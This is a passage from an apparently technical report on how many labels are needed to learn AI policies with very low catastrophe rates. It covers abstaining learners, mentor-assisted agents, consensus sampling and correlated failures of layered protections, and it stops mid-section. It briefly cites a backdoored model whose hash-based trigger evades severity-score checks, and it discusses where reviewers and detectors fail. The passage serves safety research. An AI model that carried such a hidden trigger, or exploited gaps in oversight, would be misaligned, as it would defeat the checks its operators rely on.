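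A learner can generate its own invalid examples without any validity checks. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) assume that the examples are spread evenly over an unknown valid set. The learner's early guesses at this set are usually so oversized that a random output from one is almost certainly invalid, so the learner can label it that way. Training on these labels at least halves the guess's size each round, until it is no longer vastly larger than the valid set. A further learning step then removes most of the remaining errors. Real logs are rarely spread so evenly, since one safe command may appear thousands of times and another only once.

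### Invalid outputs during training

The learners proposed by Hanneke and colleagues and by Rittler and Chaudhuri may generate billions of invalid outputs before they finish. This does no harm if a reviewer can judge each output before anything acts on it, as with a drafted command or a proposed prescription, and both query counts then also apply to catastrophic outputs. Hanneke and colleagues suggest using a compiler to check automatically whether a formula is well formed, and it can reject bad ones without risk. If the only way to judge a server command is to run it on a live server, the counts are no use, because the learner would cause the catastrophes it is supposed to prevent.

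The counts also assume a single distribution over outputs. A model that answers requests has a different distribution for each request, so ε₂ becomes an average over the input distribution and gives no protection against hostile users.

Some results cover learners that may release invalid outputs while they are still learning. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) studies a learner that outputs a new string at each step and then sees a valid one, but never finds out whether its own string was valid. The learner gives each candidate language a weight and outputs the string with the largest total weight across the languages that contain it. After seeing the valid string, it drops the languages that don't contain that string and doubles the weight of those that contain it but not the learner's own string.

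The total weight never grows, because the languages containing the learner's string had at least as much weight as those containing the valid one. Each invalid output doubles the weight of the true language, so N candidate languages allow at most log₂ N invalid outputs. With ln N = 1,000, that is 1,442, which is a small number if the outputs are harmless nonsense but far too many if they are catastrophes. A better algorithm can't always avoid invalid outputs, because if two candidate languages share only a finite number of strings, an adversary can use up the shared ones and force the learner to guess.

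In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) consider a learner that sees examples of a target language and labelled examples of a harmful one. The learner must eventually produce only new, harmless strings from the target language. Some algorithm can always do this for any countable list of candidate languages if there is no harmful language to avoid, but adding one makes the task impossible in general.

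The proof shows that such an algorithm could compare any two candidate languages. We would call one the target and the other harmful, then see whether the algorithm finds a string that is only in the target. These comparisons would show which candidates contain which others, and that would be enough to identify an unknown language from valid examples alone, which is impossible in general. The theorem doesn't contradict the finite counts above, because it requires errors to stop completely and assumes the learner can't query strings of its own choosing.

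Developers who have several models can avoid validity queries in another way. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) pick one of k models at random and sample an output from it. They accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. The procedure gives no answer after R rejections.

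The resulting rate of invalid outputs is at most R times the average rate of the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are. With R = 100, three models with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸ would limit the combined rate to at most one in a million, even if two other models were malicious. However, the procedure often gives no answer if the safe models assign very different probabilities to the same text, as even harmless language models may do. Developers also need reason to believe that three of the models are that safe, and a zero-failure test would take 300 million labels per model.

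## Letting the policy refuse or ask for help

Consensus sampling stays safe partly by giving no answer when the models disagree. A policy that never answers has a catastrophe rate of zero and needs no labels, but it is useless. A safe default is an action that is never catastrophic, such as refusing or handing over to a person. A policy with a safe default needs two targets, a low catastrophe rate and a low refusal rate.

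### How the label cost reappears as refusals

Suppose the controller at the chemical plant can now shut the plant down safely in any alarm state. A separate coin toss again decides the safe action in each of 999 rare states, but these states now have a total probability of 2.7%. After 37,000 random examples, each rare state has turned up once on average, but about 37% of them, with a total probability of 1%, have not turned up at all. If the controller shuts down in every unseen state, it refuses on 1% of inputs and never causes an explosion, whereas guessing in those states would cause an explosion on 0.5% of inputs.

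*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves a general version of this trade-off. For any class of VC dimension d and any learner, there is an input distribution on which, after m random examples, the catastrophe rate plus half the refusal rate has at least a 5% chance of being at least about d/(16m). A refusal counts for half because a guess would be right half the time.

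With d = 1,000 and a target rate of one in a million, this gives a minimum of 42 million labels if the refusal rate must also be one in a million. If the operator accepts refusals on 1% of inputs, the minimum falls to 12,500. The plant controller comes fairly close to that minimum. If the plant has only 1,000 possible states, 37,000 labels keep the average refusal rate at or below 1% for *every* input distribution, with no explosions. The number of labels needed depends on how many refusals the operator will accept, and most operators can accept far more refusals than catastrophes.

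Refusing can replace labels. In the server example, every dangerous input lies in a known region, and a random input falls in that region with probability 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Learning the safe action in each of the region's cells took 180 million random examples to reach an average catastrophe rate of one in a million. An agent that hands every input in the region to an engineer needs no labels there, and the engineer gets about eight requests per million inputs.

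### Acting only when every candidate agrees

The plant controller follows a general rule, which is to keep every function in the class that fits all the labels so far and to act only if all of them classify the action as safe. In the realizable case, the correct function always fits the labels, so the rule never causes a catastrophe. This guarantee holds for every draw of examples, so there is no failure probability δ. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that no learner with the same guarantee can refuse less often. If two remaining functions label an input differently, either could be correct, so acting on that input risks an error.

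Under the rule, the valve controller opens the valve only at pressures up to the highest harmless one among its examples. After 1,000 examples, it needlessly keeps the valve shut on about one input in 1,000 and never opens it at a catastrophic pressure. Locating the cut-off to within one in a million took 3.7 million labels.

For a finite class of M functions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the refusal rate is at most (M ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. The corresponding bound for an ordinary learner has ln M in place of M ln 2. The terms differ because the cautious rule depends on the whole set of remaining functions, and M functions form 2^M possible sets. If the functions in a set disagree on more than a fraction r of inputs, the probability that all m examples miss those inputs is at most (1 − r)^m. Summing this probability over all 2^M sets gives the bound.

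With 1,000 functions and δ = 5%, 70,000 labels are enough for a refusal rate of 1% and no catastrophes. Without refusals, the corresponding formula gives 9.9 million labels for a catastrophe rate of one in a million. The advantage disappears for large classes of functions. If the number of possible inputs is smaller than M, it can replace M in the bound, but the server trees have about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

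Some classes do have this dependence on M. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely inputs is dangerous. Each harmless label shows that only that input is safe, so the cautious rule keeps refusing on every unseen input until it encounters the dangerous one.

The pump with a dangerous band of speeds is worse still. The plant controller could recognise a new state, but pump speeds vary continuously, so almost every speed is new. If all the labels so far are harmless, a very narrow dangerous band could still lie around any untried speed, so the rule refuses at practically every speed. Accepting a small catastrophe rate doesn't help much. After 37,000 examples, there is a 69% chance that none fell in a band with a probability of one in 100,000. If the learner then refuses at 1% of speeds, chosen without knowing where the band is, it will almost certainly leave the band uncovered, and its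 catastrophe rate will be ten times the target.

When a policy compares a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold, how often it refuses depends on the input distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the correct line passes between them. However many points are labelled, a line can still cut off a small piece of an arc between two of them. Lines that fit all the labels therefore disagree about every new input, and the policy always refuses.

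If the inputs instead come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters), the refusal rate falls at least as fast as (ln m)^(n²)/m, where n is the number of measurements and we ignore constants and δ. For two measurements and a million examples, this bound is about 4%. For ten measurements, the bound is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, until m passes about 10²⁸¹, although the actual refusal rate may be much lower.

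To apply the rule to a new input, the learner checks whether some function fits all the labels if the input counts as safe, and whether some function fits them if it counts as catastrophic. If both exist, it refuses. This avoids listing the remaining functions, and for weighted-sum rules each check is a fast computation. Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so they can usually fit either answer. A cautious learner that considers every function such a network can represent would therefore refuse almost everything. An operator can test for this by measuring the refusal rate, which takes only unlabelled inputs.

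The rule's certainty also requires the class to contain a perfect function. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops this assumption and shows that a learner that may abstain can still match the best function in the class. Under a condition on how the losses vary, the part of the input space where the learner abstains shrinks at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. However, matching the best function doesn't prevent catastrophes that the function itself causes.

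### Learners that know what they know

In selective classification, the learner trains on random examples and then refuses to answer on some fresh ones. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, instead consider a learner that faces inputs in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it is shown the correct answer. A run fails if the learner gives even one inaccurate answer, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The goal is to bound the number of times the learner says "I don't know".

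For a finite class of M functions without noise, the learner outputs "I don't know" at most M − 1 times, because it does so only when the remaining functions disagree, and each answer it then receives rules out at least one of them. In one of their examples, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever a certain customer is there and a certain peacemaker is not. With 20 regulars, there are about a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 answers before it can predict whether any group will fight.

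Some infinite classes also require only a limited number of refusals. If the output is an unknown weighted sum of d measurements, the learner can answer whenever the new input is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, because the new output is the same weighted sum of their outputs. It says "I don't know" at most d times.

Noise raises these numbers sharply. The bound that Li and colleagues use requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations to estimate a single unknown probability to within ε, or 1.8 trillion when ε is one in a million and δ is 5%. A safety check needs fewer, since three million harmless results are enough to show that a probability is *below* one in a million. The framework needs more because it requires the same accuracy whatever the probability is.

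A learner that asks for help whenever it is unsure can also need exponentially more requests than a guessing learner makes mistakes. Suppose a rule answers yes only if every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from n candidate conditions. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask for on the order of 2^(n/2) answers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 candidates.

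The effect on safety depends on whether "yes" means that an action is safe or catastrophic. If an action is *safe* only when all the conditions hold, answering "no" when unsure means refusing. The learner then never causes a catastrophe and refuses needlessly at most 101 times, provided it learns afterwards which refusals were needless. If an action is *catastrophic* only when all the conditions hold, as in the hidden leaf of a decision tree, answering "no" means acting, and each mistake is a catastrophe. Avoiding them all can then take the exponential number of refusals.

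Tolerating even one catastrophe can greatly reduce how often the learner refuses. Suppose a million functions remain and there are two possible answers. The learner refuses whenever at least 1,000 functions support each answer. This can happen at most 1,000 times, because learning the correct answer after each refusal rules out at least 1,000 functions. Otherwise, the learner goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 functions remain, and the learner can then refuse whenever they disagree. It refuses at most about 2,000 times in total, compared with up to 999,999 times if no catastrophe is acceptable.

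Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, recommends this kind of learning for settings where one wrong prediction can be catastrophic. It also warns that such bounds are hard to prove except for linear predictors and small finite classes.

### When too few questions make catastrophe almost certain

Plaut and colleagues give the agent advice from a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system, instead of the correct answer. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice we see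 only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

As T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should shrink. The mentor can be imperfect. If the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, the agent's chance is at most 1% plus its regret.

To learn about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent must be able to apply advice from one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent faces x but takes the mentor's action for another input x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For a fixed L, advice about a very similar input is therefore almost as good as advice about the input itself.

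Even so, they prove that any agent whose questions become rare can have a regret close to 1 in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into f equal sections. For each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle, the most that local generalization allows. Because the tosses are independent, the agent can't use advice from one section to choose the safe action in the next.

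Suppose L = 1, there are a million sections, and the agent asks 10,000 questions over 100 million steps. The agent never asks a question in at least 99% of the sections, and in those it picks the wrong action half the time on average. No single mistake carries a risk above one in two million. But the average risk per step is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the agent's chance of surviving all 100 million steps is about four in a million, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

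The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about most of them. Mistakes become milder as sections are added, and with as many sections as steps, even an agent that is always wrong survives with probability at least e^(−L/2). The proof sets the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps, which works whenever questions grow more slowly than steps. The proof holds even if the agent knows L and every input in advance.

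### An algorithm that needs less and less help

The construction requires ever more complicated mentors, because the VC dimension of their possible policies equals the number of sections. Plaut and colleagues show that catastrophe is avoidable if the agent is given a simpler class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension d, or finite VC dimension d with a limit on how concentrated the inputs are. Under that limit, an adversary may choose the distribution of each input, but no region may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution.

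The agent combines two methods:

- It keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and usually follows a policy drawn in proportion to the weights. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree.
- Before acting, it looks for an earlier input on which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If none is close enough, it asks.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage from each one. For inputs with n dimensions, the agent sets the permitted distance at T^(−2/(2n+1)). Leaving out d, σ and logarithms, it makes on the order of T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each with a risk of at most L × T^(−2/(2n+1)). The number of mistakes grows with T, but the risk of each one shrinks faster. Since the gap between two products of probabilities is no larger than the sum of the step-by-step gaps,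 multiplying the two bounds limits the regret. The full results, up to constant factors, are:

- regret of (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T
- T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) ln T + Rⁿ) questions, where R is the largest distance between any two inputs.

(For a class with finite Littlestone dimension, σ drops out.) The table shows only the powers of T, so the actual bounds are larger.

| Dimensions n | Regret factor after a million steps | Share of steps with a question | Steps until the regret factor is 1% |
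|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 93% | 97% | 10⁴⁰² |

The agent needs advice in every small region of the input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the space's dimension n. For a camera image or a page of text described by hundreds of numbers, the theorem shows that the agent eventually becomes safe and self-sufficient, but this would take longer than any deployment will last.

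For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm with explicit constants that works for inputs in any order. It divides the range into short stretches, asks the mentor once in each, and splits any stretch it uses often. Suppose the mentor's policy switches action once, as with a cut-off, and the inputs lie in a range of length 1. With L = 1, the algorithm can keep its regret to 1% over a million steps with at most 100,000 questions. With L = 100, the maximum rises to a million questions, one for every step.

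### Rewards and irreversible mistakes

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might accomplish nothing else, and in this model its actions don't affect which inputs come next. Plaut and colleagues (2025) let actions change the agent's situation permanently and measure the total reward it collects. The agent can never start again, and it may never see the same situation twice. They compare its reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same situation but chooses their own actions, so if the agent ruins its prospects at the first step, the comparison includes the reward it loses at every later step.

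They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough in the first model also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor. The total shortfall in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret in the first model, when that regret is defined by adding up the risks instead of multiplying payoffs.

The proof splits the shortfall into the part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and the part that comes from ending up in worse situations than the mentor. Local generalization now applies to the chances of reaching each next situation, so a slightly wrong action is only slightly more likely to send the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Each such departure can lose at most the reward of all the remaining steps, which explains the factor of about T.

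The resulting shortfall is of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ), and the number of questions grows with the same power of T. Ignoring the other factors, the average shortfall per step falls as T^(−1/4) for n = 1, which gives about 3% after a million steps. For n = 10, the same calculation gives 53%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than asking all the time when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could help a great deal.

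### Bayesian learners and estimates of risk

A Bayesian agent decides when to ask for help using the probabilities it assigns to possible models of the world, rather than by measuring distances. According to Plaut and colleagues, most work on such agents, including Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper, focuses on safety. Where this work guarantees reward, the guarantee is relative only to what the agent can still achieve after its earlier errors.

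Vanessa Kosoy's delegative learning (2019) guarantees reward in environments with irreversible mistakes. The mentor may be far from optimal, as long as they take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then eventually outperform the mentor, which Plaut's agent has no guarantee of doing. Kosoy's bound also avoids the exponential growth with n, but it assumes finitely many situations and possible world models, and it grows in proportion to the number of situations.

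A Bayesian agent's safety can depend heavily on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Suppose the agent acts only when it estimates the chance of catastrophe to be below ε, and otherwise asks for help. Its catastrophe rate, averaged over the worlds in its prior, is then below ε even with no labelled examples. But its rate in the actual world can be as high as ε/w, where w is the prior probability of that world. To guarantee a rate of one in a million in a world with a prior probability of 0.1%, the agent must ask whenever it estimates the risk to be above one in a billion. If the prior leaves out the actual world, there is no guarantee.

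The adversarial version of Jessica Taylor's proposal needs only estimates of how often to check each policy, not a full model of the world. At each step, the learner chooses one of K policies, then randomly either deploys the policy's action or only has it evaluated. The riskier the action seems, the more likely the learner is to have it evaluated, and if the risk is too high, the learner never deploys it. Both the regret and the number of evaluations grow as T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance τ.

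Here, regret is lost reward, and each catastrophe reduces the reward by 1/τ. Since a risk-free policy exists, the expected number of catastrophes is at most τ times the sum of T and the regret. With a million steps and τ = 10⁻⁸, this bound is 0.01 plus τ times the regret. The exponents of T don't depend on the input dimension, because the estimates already contain the information that Plaut's agent has to collect from its mentor.

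### Mentors who are late or wrong

All these methods assume that refusing or asking is safe, and often it isn't. A car in the fast lane can't safely stop and wait for advice. Suppose a policy asks for help on 1% of inputs, one question in 10,000 gets no answer in time, and one unanswered question in 100 ends in catastrophe. The delays alone then produce a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸ per decision, which is already the maximum for the operator who accepts a 1% risk over a million decisions.

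The mentor's errors matter more as the policy improves, because the policy hands over the hardest cases. If the engineer in the server example chooses the wrong action for 1% of the inputs from the dangerous region, the catastrophe rate is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. That is well below a target of one in a million but nearly eight times the stricter target of 10⁻⁸. An agent that learns from this engineer may also repeat the errors without asking again.

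A heavy workload makes such errors more likely. If a service gets a million requests a day and its policy refuses 1% of them, reviewers must answer 10,000 questions a day. At a minute each, that takes about 21 people working eight hours. If nearly all the questions turn out to be harmless, the reviewers have little reason to stay alert.

### Similar inputs with different safe actions

The report's simplest example violates the local generalization assumption. Opening the valve is harmless just below the cut-off and certain to be catastrophic just above it, so no finite L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this assumption, any agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the inputs are uniformly distributed and the mentor's policy depends only on whether the input lies in a particular interval.

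In the proof, one of f sections is special, and the agent doesn't know which. Any wrong action in that section, or a false alarm in another, is immediately catastrophic. With the earlier numbers, an agent that asks 10,000 questions has at most a 1% chance of finding the special section among a million, but about 100 of its 100 million inputs fall in that section. This is the same problem as the pump's hidden band, and here even a mentor who answers perfectly doesn't help, because the agent doesn't know when to ask.

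Plaut and colleagues reply that the description of the inputs can be chosen to suit the assumption. If the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray grew from 3 to 3.1 millimetres, a good description would place those two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the description, only how far each new input is from earlier ones. But a distance measure that separates all such pairs already contains much of what the agent was supposed to learn about which inputs are dangerous. For example, a command that deletes a test folder may differ by only one word from a command that deletes the customer records. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

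The distance measure must be very accurate. In one dimension, the algorithm's bound allows on the order of 100 mistakes in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and relies on each mistake being nearly harmless. If the measure wrongly places a safe input next to a lethal one, one of those mistakes can be catastrophic.

### When every candidate is wrong

A cautious learner can also be confidently wrong if its hypothesis class leaves out the truth. Suppose the valve is dangerous to open at very low pressures as well as high ones, but the learner considers only cut-offs above which opening it is dangerous. After one harmless example at a medium pressure, every remaining cut-off classifies all lower pressures as harmless, so the learner opens the valve at a dangerously low pressure without refusing or asking for help.

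The operator could prevent this by using a richer class that allows a dangerous band anywhere. The learner would then treat the low pressures as possibly dangerous, but it would treat nearly every other untried pressure the same way, so it would refuse almost all the time.

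## Judging assumptions that promise faster learning

The 1/ε cost of learning arises because random labels can't separate two policies that differ on a single rare input until that input turns up. Anyone who claims that some structure in the problem makes safety much cheaper to learn has to say what else would separate them. Two questions are enough to judge most claims of this kind:

- Which assumption behind the lower bound does the claim drop? The bound assumes random examples, labels that reveal only which action is safe, no safe default, unrelated rare situations and the least favourable input distribution.
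- Can anyone check the replacement without labelling about 1/ε random examples?

If the server agent's operators copy the path to the dangerous region from a specification, they replace random examples with chosen ones. They can check the specification by reading it, but reading won't reveal a danger that its writers overlooked. Assuming local generalization removes the assumption that rare situations are unrelated, but confirming that no lethal input lies close to a safe one can take as many labels as the bound requires. Work on the network's internal structure, such as Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, gives the tester more information than outputs alone.

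### A prior that favours safe policies

Pretraining gives a language model strong tendencies before anyone labels its outputs for safety. We can describe these tendencies as a prior, which assigns each policy in the class a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the learner must fix them before seeing the labels. A good prior gives a fairly high weight, w, to some policy that is always safe.

The effect on the label count follows from the bound for finite classes, which *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) also uses. That bound in effect divides the failure probability δ equally among M policies. The learner can instead give each policy a share of δ proportional to its weight. A policy of weight w with a catastrophe rate above ε fits all m labels with probability at most e^(−εm). This is no more than the policy's share, wδ, once m reaches (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/ε.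 That many labels are enough if the learner picks the heaviest policy that fits them. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 5%.

| Prior weight of the safe policy | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.7 million |
| 1/100 | 7.6 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 26 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2.3 billion |

Even a prior weight of w = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives a lower count than the 9.7 billion labels that suffice for an arbitrary class with d = 1,000. So a prior can greatly reduce the part of the count that depends on d. But it does not remove the factor 1/ε, and as w approaches 1 the count falls only to the three million labels that a zero-failure test needs.

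Nobody knows how much weight pretraining gives to safe policies. An operator doesn't need to know this if they test the finished policy, but that again takes three million labels. Engineers could use fewer labels if they can recognise rare situations without them. Guessing in unseen rare states gave the controller at the chemical plant an average catastrophe rate of three in a million. If pretraining led it to the safe action in 99% of those states, the rate would be six in a hundred million. To confirm the 99% figure, engineers could draw 300 unseen rare states at random and check that the controller handles all of them safely. They would first need a way to draw from all such states, including the ones they hadn't thought of.

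### Error rates that fall exponentially

PAC theory lets the worst distribution change with the number of examples, m. Bousquet and colleagues instead fix the distribution and follow the learner's average error as m grows. They prove that every nontrivial class has one of three best possible "universal rates": the error falls exponentially, falls in proportion to 1/m, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. The constants may depend on the distribution. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Zhang) extends this result to policies with many possible outputs, up to logarithmic factors. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) adds another possible rate, log(m)/m, for learners that pick a function with the fewest errors on their examples.

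Whether exponential decay avoids the 1/ε requirement on labelled examples depends on when the decay begins. Showing that the decay exists is not enough, because every finite class has it, and a network with a fixed number of parameters stored at fixed precision belongs to a finite class. The plant controller has it too.

Suppose the plant has one common alarm state, where the safe action is known, and one rare state of probability p, where a single coin toss has fixed which action is safe. The controller has to guess only if none of the m examples includes the rare state, so its expected catastrophe rate is (p/2)(1 − p)^m, or about (p/2)e^(−pm). Bousquet and colleagues use the same argument with p = 1/2 to show that no learner's error rate can fall faster than exponentially.

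| Random labels m | Expected rate, p = 10⁻³ | Expected rate, p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | Below 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The decay starts to help only after about 1/p examples. If a plant has both kinds of rare state, an engineer who extrapolates from the more common one will predict a rate of about two in a hundred million after 10,000 labelled examples. The true average is about 200 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the rarer state, which probably never appeared in those examples.

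Now suppose the plant has an endless list of alarm states, each half as common as the one before, with a separate coin toss for each. After a million examples, the expected catastrophe rate is about 0.7 in a million, and halving it takes another million examples. However long training lasts, some states will be too rare to have appeared. Bousquet and colleagues use a distribution of this shape to prove that many classes, including cut-offs, can't have exponential decay.

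Universal rates do not assume the least favourable distribution. To rely on them, an operator must know that no dangerous situation has a probability between ε and some much larger p. If nobody can recognise dangerous situations in unlabelled data, ruling out one with probability just above ε takes about as many labels as a zero-failure test.

A margin condition is easier to check. It requires that few or no inputs lie near the boundary between safe and catastrophic, and Bousquet and colleagues list several papers that derive exponential rates from it for standard algorithms. For example, suppose pressures between 90 and 110 bar never occur and the valve's cut-off lies somewhere in that gap. The controller sets its own cut-off halfway between the highest harmless example and the lowest catastrophic one. If it has seen at least one example between 70 and 90 bar and one between 110 and 130,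 its cut-off falls in the gap and it makes no errors. If 5% of readings fall in each of those two ranges, 72 randomly drawn labelled readings are enough to include both kinds of example with 95% confidence.

Checking whether the gap exists takes only the controller's ordinary pressure log, with no labels. But if only one reading in 100,000 is above 110 bar, it takes about 300,000 random labels to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophic example. The log also can't be used to detect a second danger, such as a harmful band at low pressure.

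### Labels that reveal near misses

The lower bound also assumes that a label shows only which action is safe. A label could instead measure how close an action came to disaster. For the valve, it might give the stress on the vessel as a percentage of the stress that would burst it. If stress rises linearly with pressure, exact readings at two harmless pressures are enough to calculate the cut-off.

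Engineers can check the straight line at other harmless pressures, and the physics of the vessel may justify extending it. Severity scores are much less useful when no milder failures lead up to the catastrophe. The model whose trigger is a hash beginning with 80 zeros can score perfectly on every other input, so the scores show no trend that would reveal the trigger.

How a learner uses the scores also affects how many labels it needs. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies predicting numerical labels under squared error. If a learner picks the best-fitting of M candidate predictors, its excess loss decays exponentially with the number of labels, m, on any fixed problem, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than √(ln M/m). Q-aggregation, which combines the candidates' predictions, keeps the exponential decay and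 improves the worst case to about ln(M)/m. With 1,000 candidates and an allowed excess loss of 0.001, this reduces the labels needed from about 7 million to 7,000, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that for countably infinite classes of predictors, learners have to trade the fixed-problem guarantee against the worst-case one.

Richer labels can also come from a teacher, meaning a model or person whose behaviour the learner copies. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2024) compare three types of label. Hard labels give the learner one output that the teacher produced for each input. Partial soft labels also give the probability that the teacher assigned to that output. Full soft labels give the teacher's probabilities for every possible output.

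Zhao and Zhu measure error by total variation distance, averaged over inputs. For each input, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the student and teacher give to any set of outputs. If the average is at most one in a million, the student's catastrophe rate exceeds the teacher's by at most one in a million. The table gives their worst-case rates for this error with S inputs, A outputs and n examples. The last column assumes 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

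| Type of label | Error after n examples | Examples for an error of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | √(SA/n) | 10¹⁷ |
| Partial soft | SA/n | 100 billion |
| Full soft | S/n | 1 billion |

Full soft labels let the student copy the teacher exactly on every input in its training data. They give no information about other inputs, so the error still can't fall faster than 1/n. If the teacher always gives the same output for the same input, hard labels already achieve that rate. Soft labels help more when the teacher itself takes small risks. If it would issue a destructive command once in 10,000 responses to some request, its full probabilities show this immediately, whereas someone observing only its outputs would need about 10,000 responses to that request.

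Partial soft labels also need a suitable training objective. Zhao and Zhu show that an obvious adaptation of cross-entropy, the usual objective, makes the student converge to the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the teacher refuses a doubtful request 1% of the time, the student would refuse it only 0.01% of the time. Matching the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this bias.

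### Protections that fail together

Operators often put several protections in a row, such as a safety-trained policy, a catastrophe detector and a human reviewer. If three protections each failed on one input in 100, and their failures were independent, all three would fail on one input in a million. An operator could measure each protection's failure rate with a few hundred labels.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification, each deciding from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference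 program.

The programs were individually very reliable, failing on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and six never failed. At these rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. One program failed on 323 inputs, and another, from the other university, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. As a backup, the second program would not have caught any of the first program's failures.

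About half the faults involved at least two programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single application and that their result doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

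The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Programs from one model, or from models with similar training data, may well share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

A long test without joint failures is weak evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a system that took a majority vote of three such programs would fail at a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If shared faults instead caused a joint failure once in ten million hours, the true rate would be more than 300 times the calculated one, but a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

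An operator can avoid the assumption by measuring how often the second protection fails on inputs where the first has failed. If the first fails on one input in 10,000 and the second must catch 99% of those failures, confirming the 99% figure takes about 300 failures of the first protection. Finding those by random sampling takes three million labels. A direct test of the whole system for a target of one in a million needs the same number, so the operator saves labels only if they have a faster way to find representative failures.

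### Nayebi's bounds on reaching agreement

General theorems have also led to the opposite claim, that no method can achieve safety. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial. They have M objectives, each scoring a task's possible states from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the states and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores differ by at most a set tolerance.

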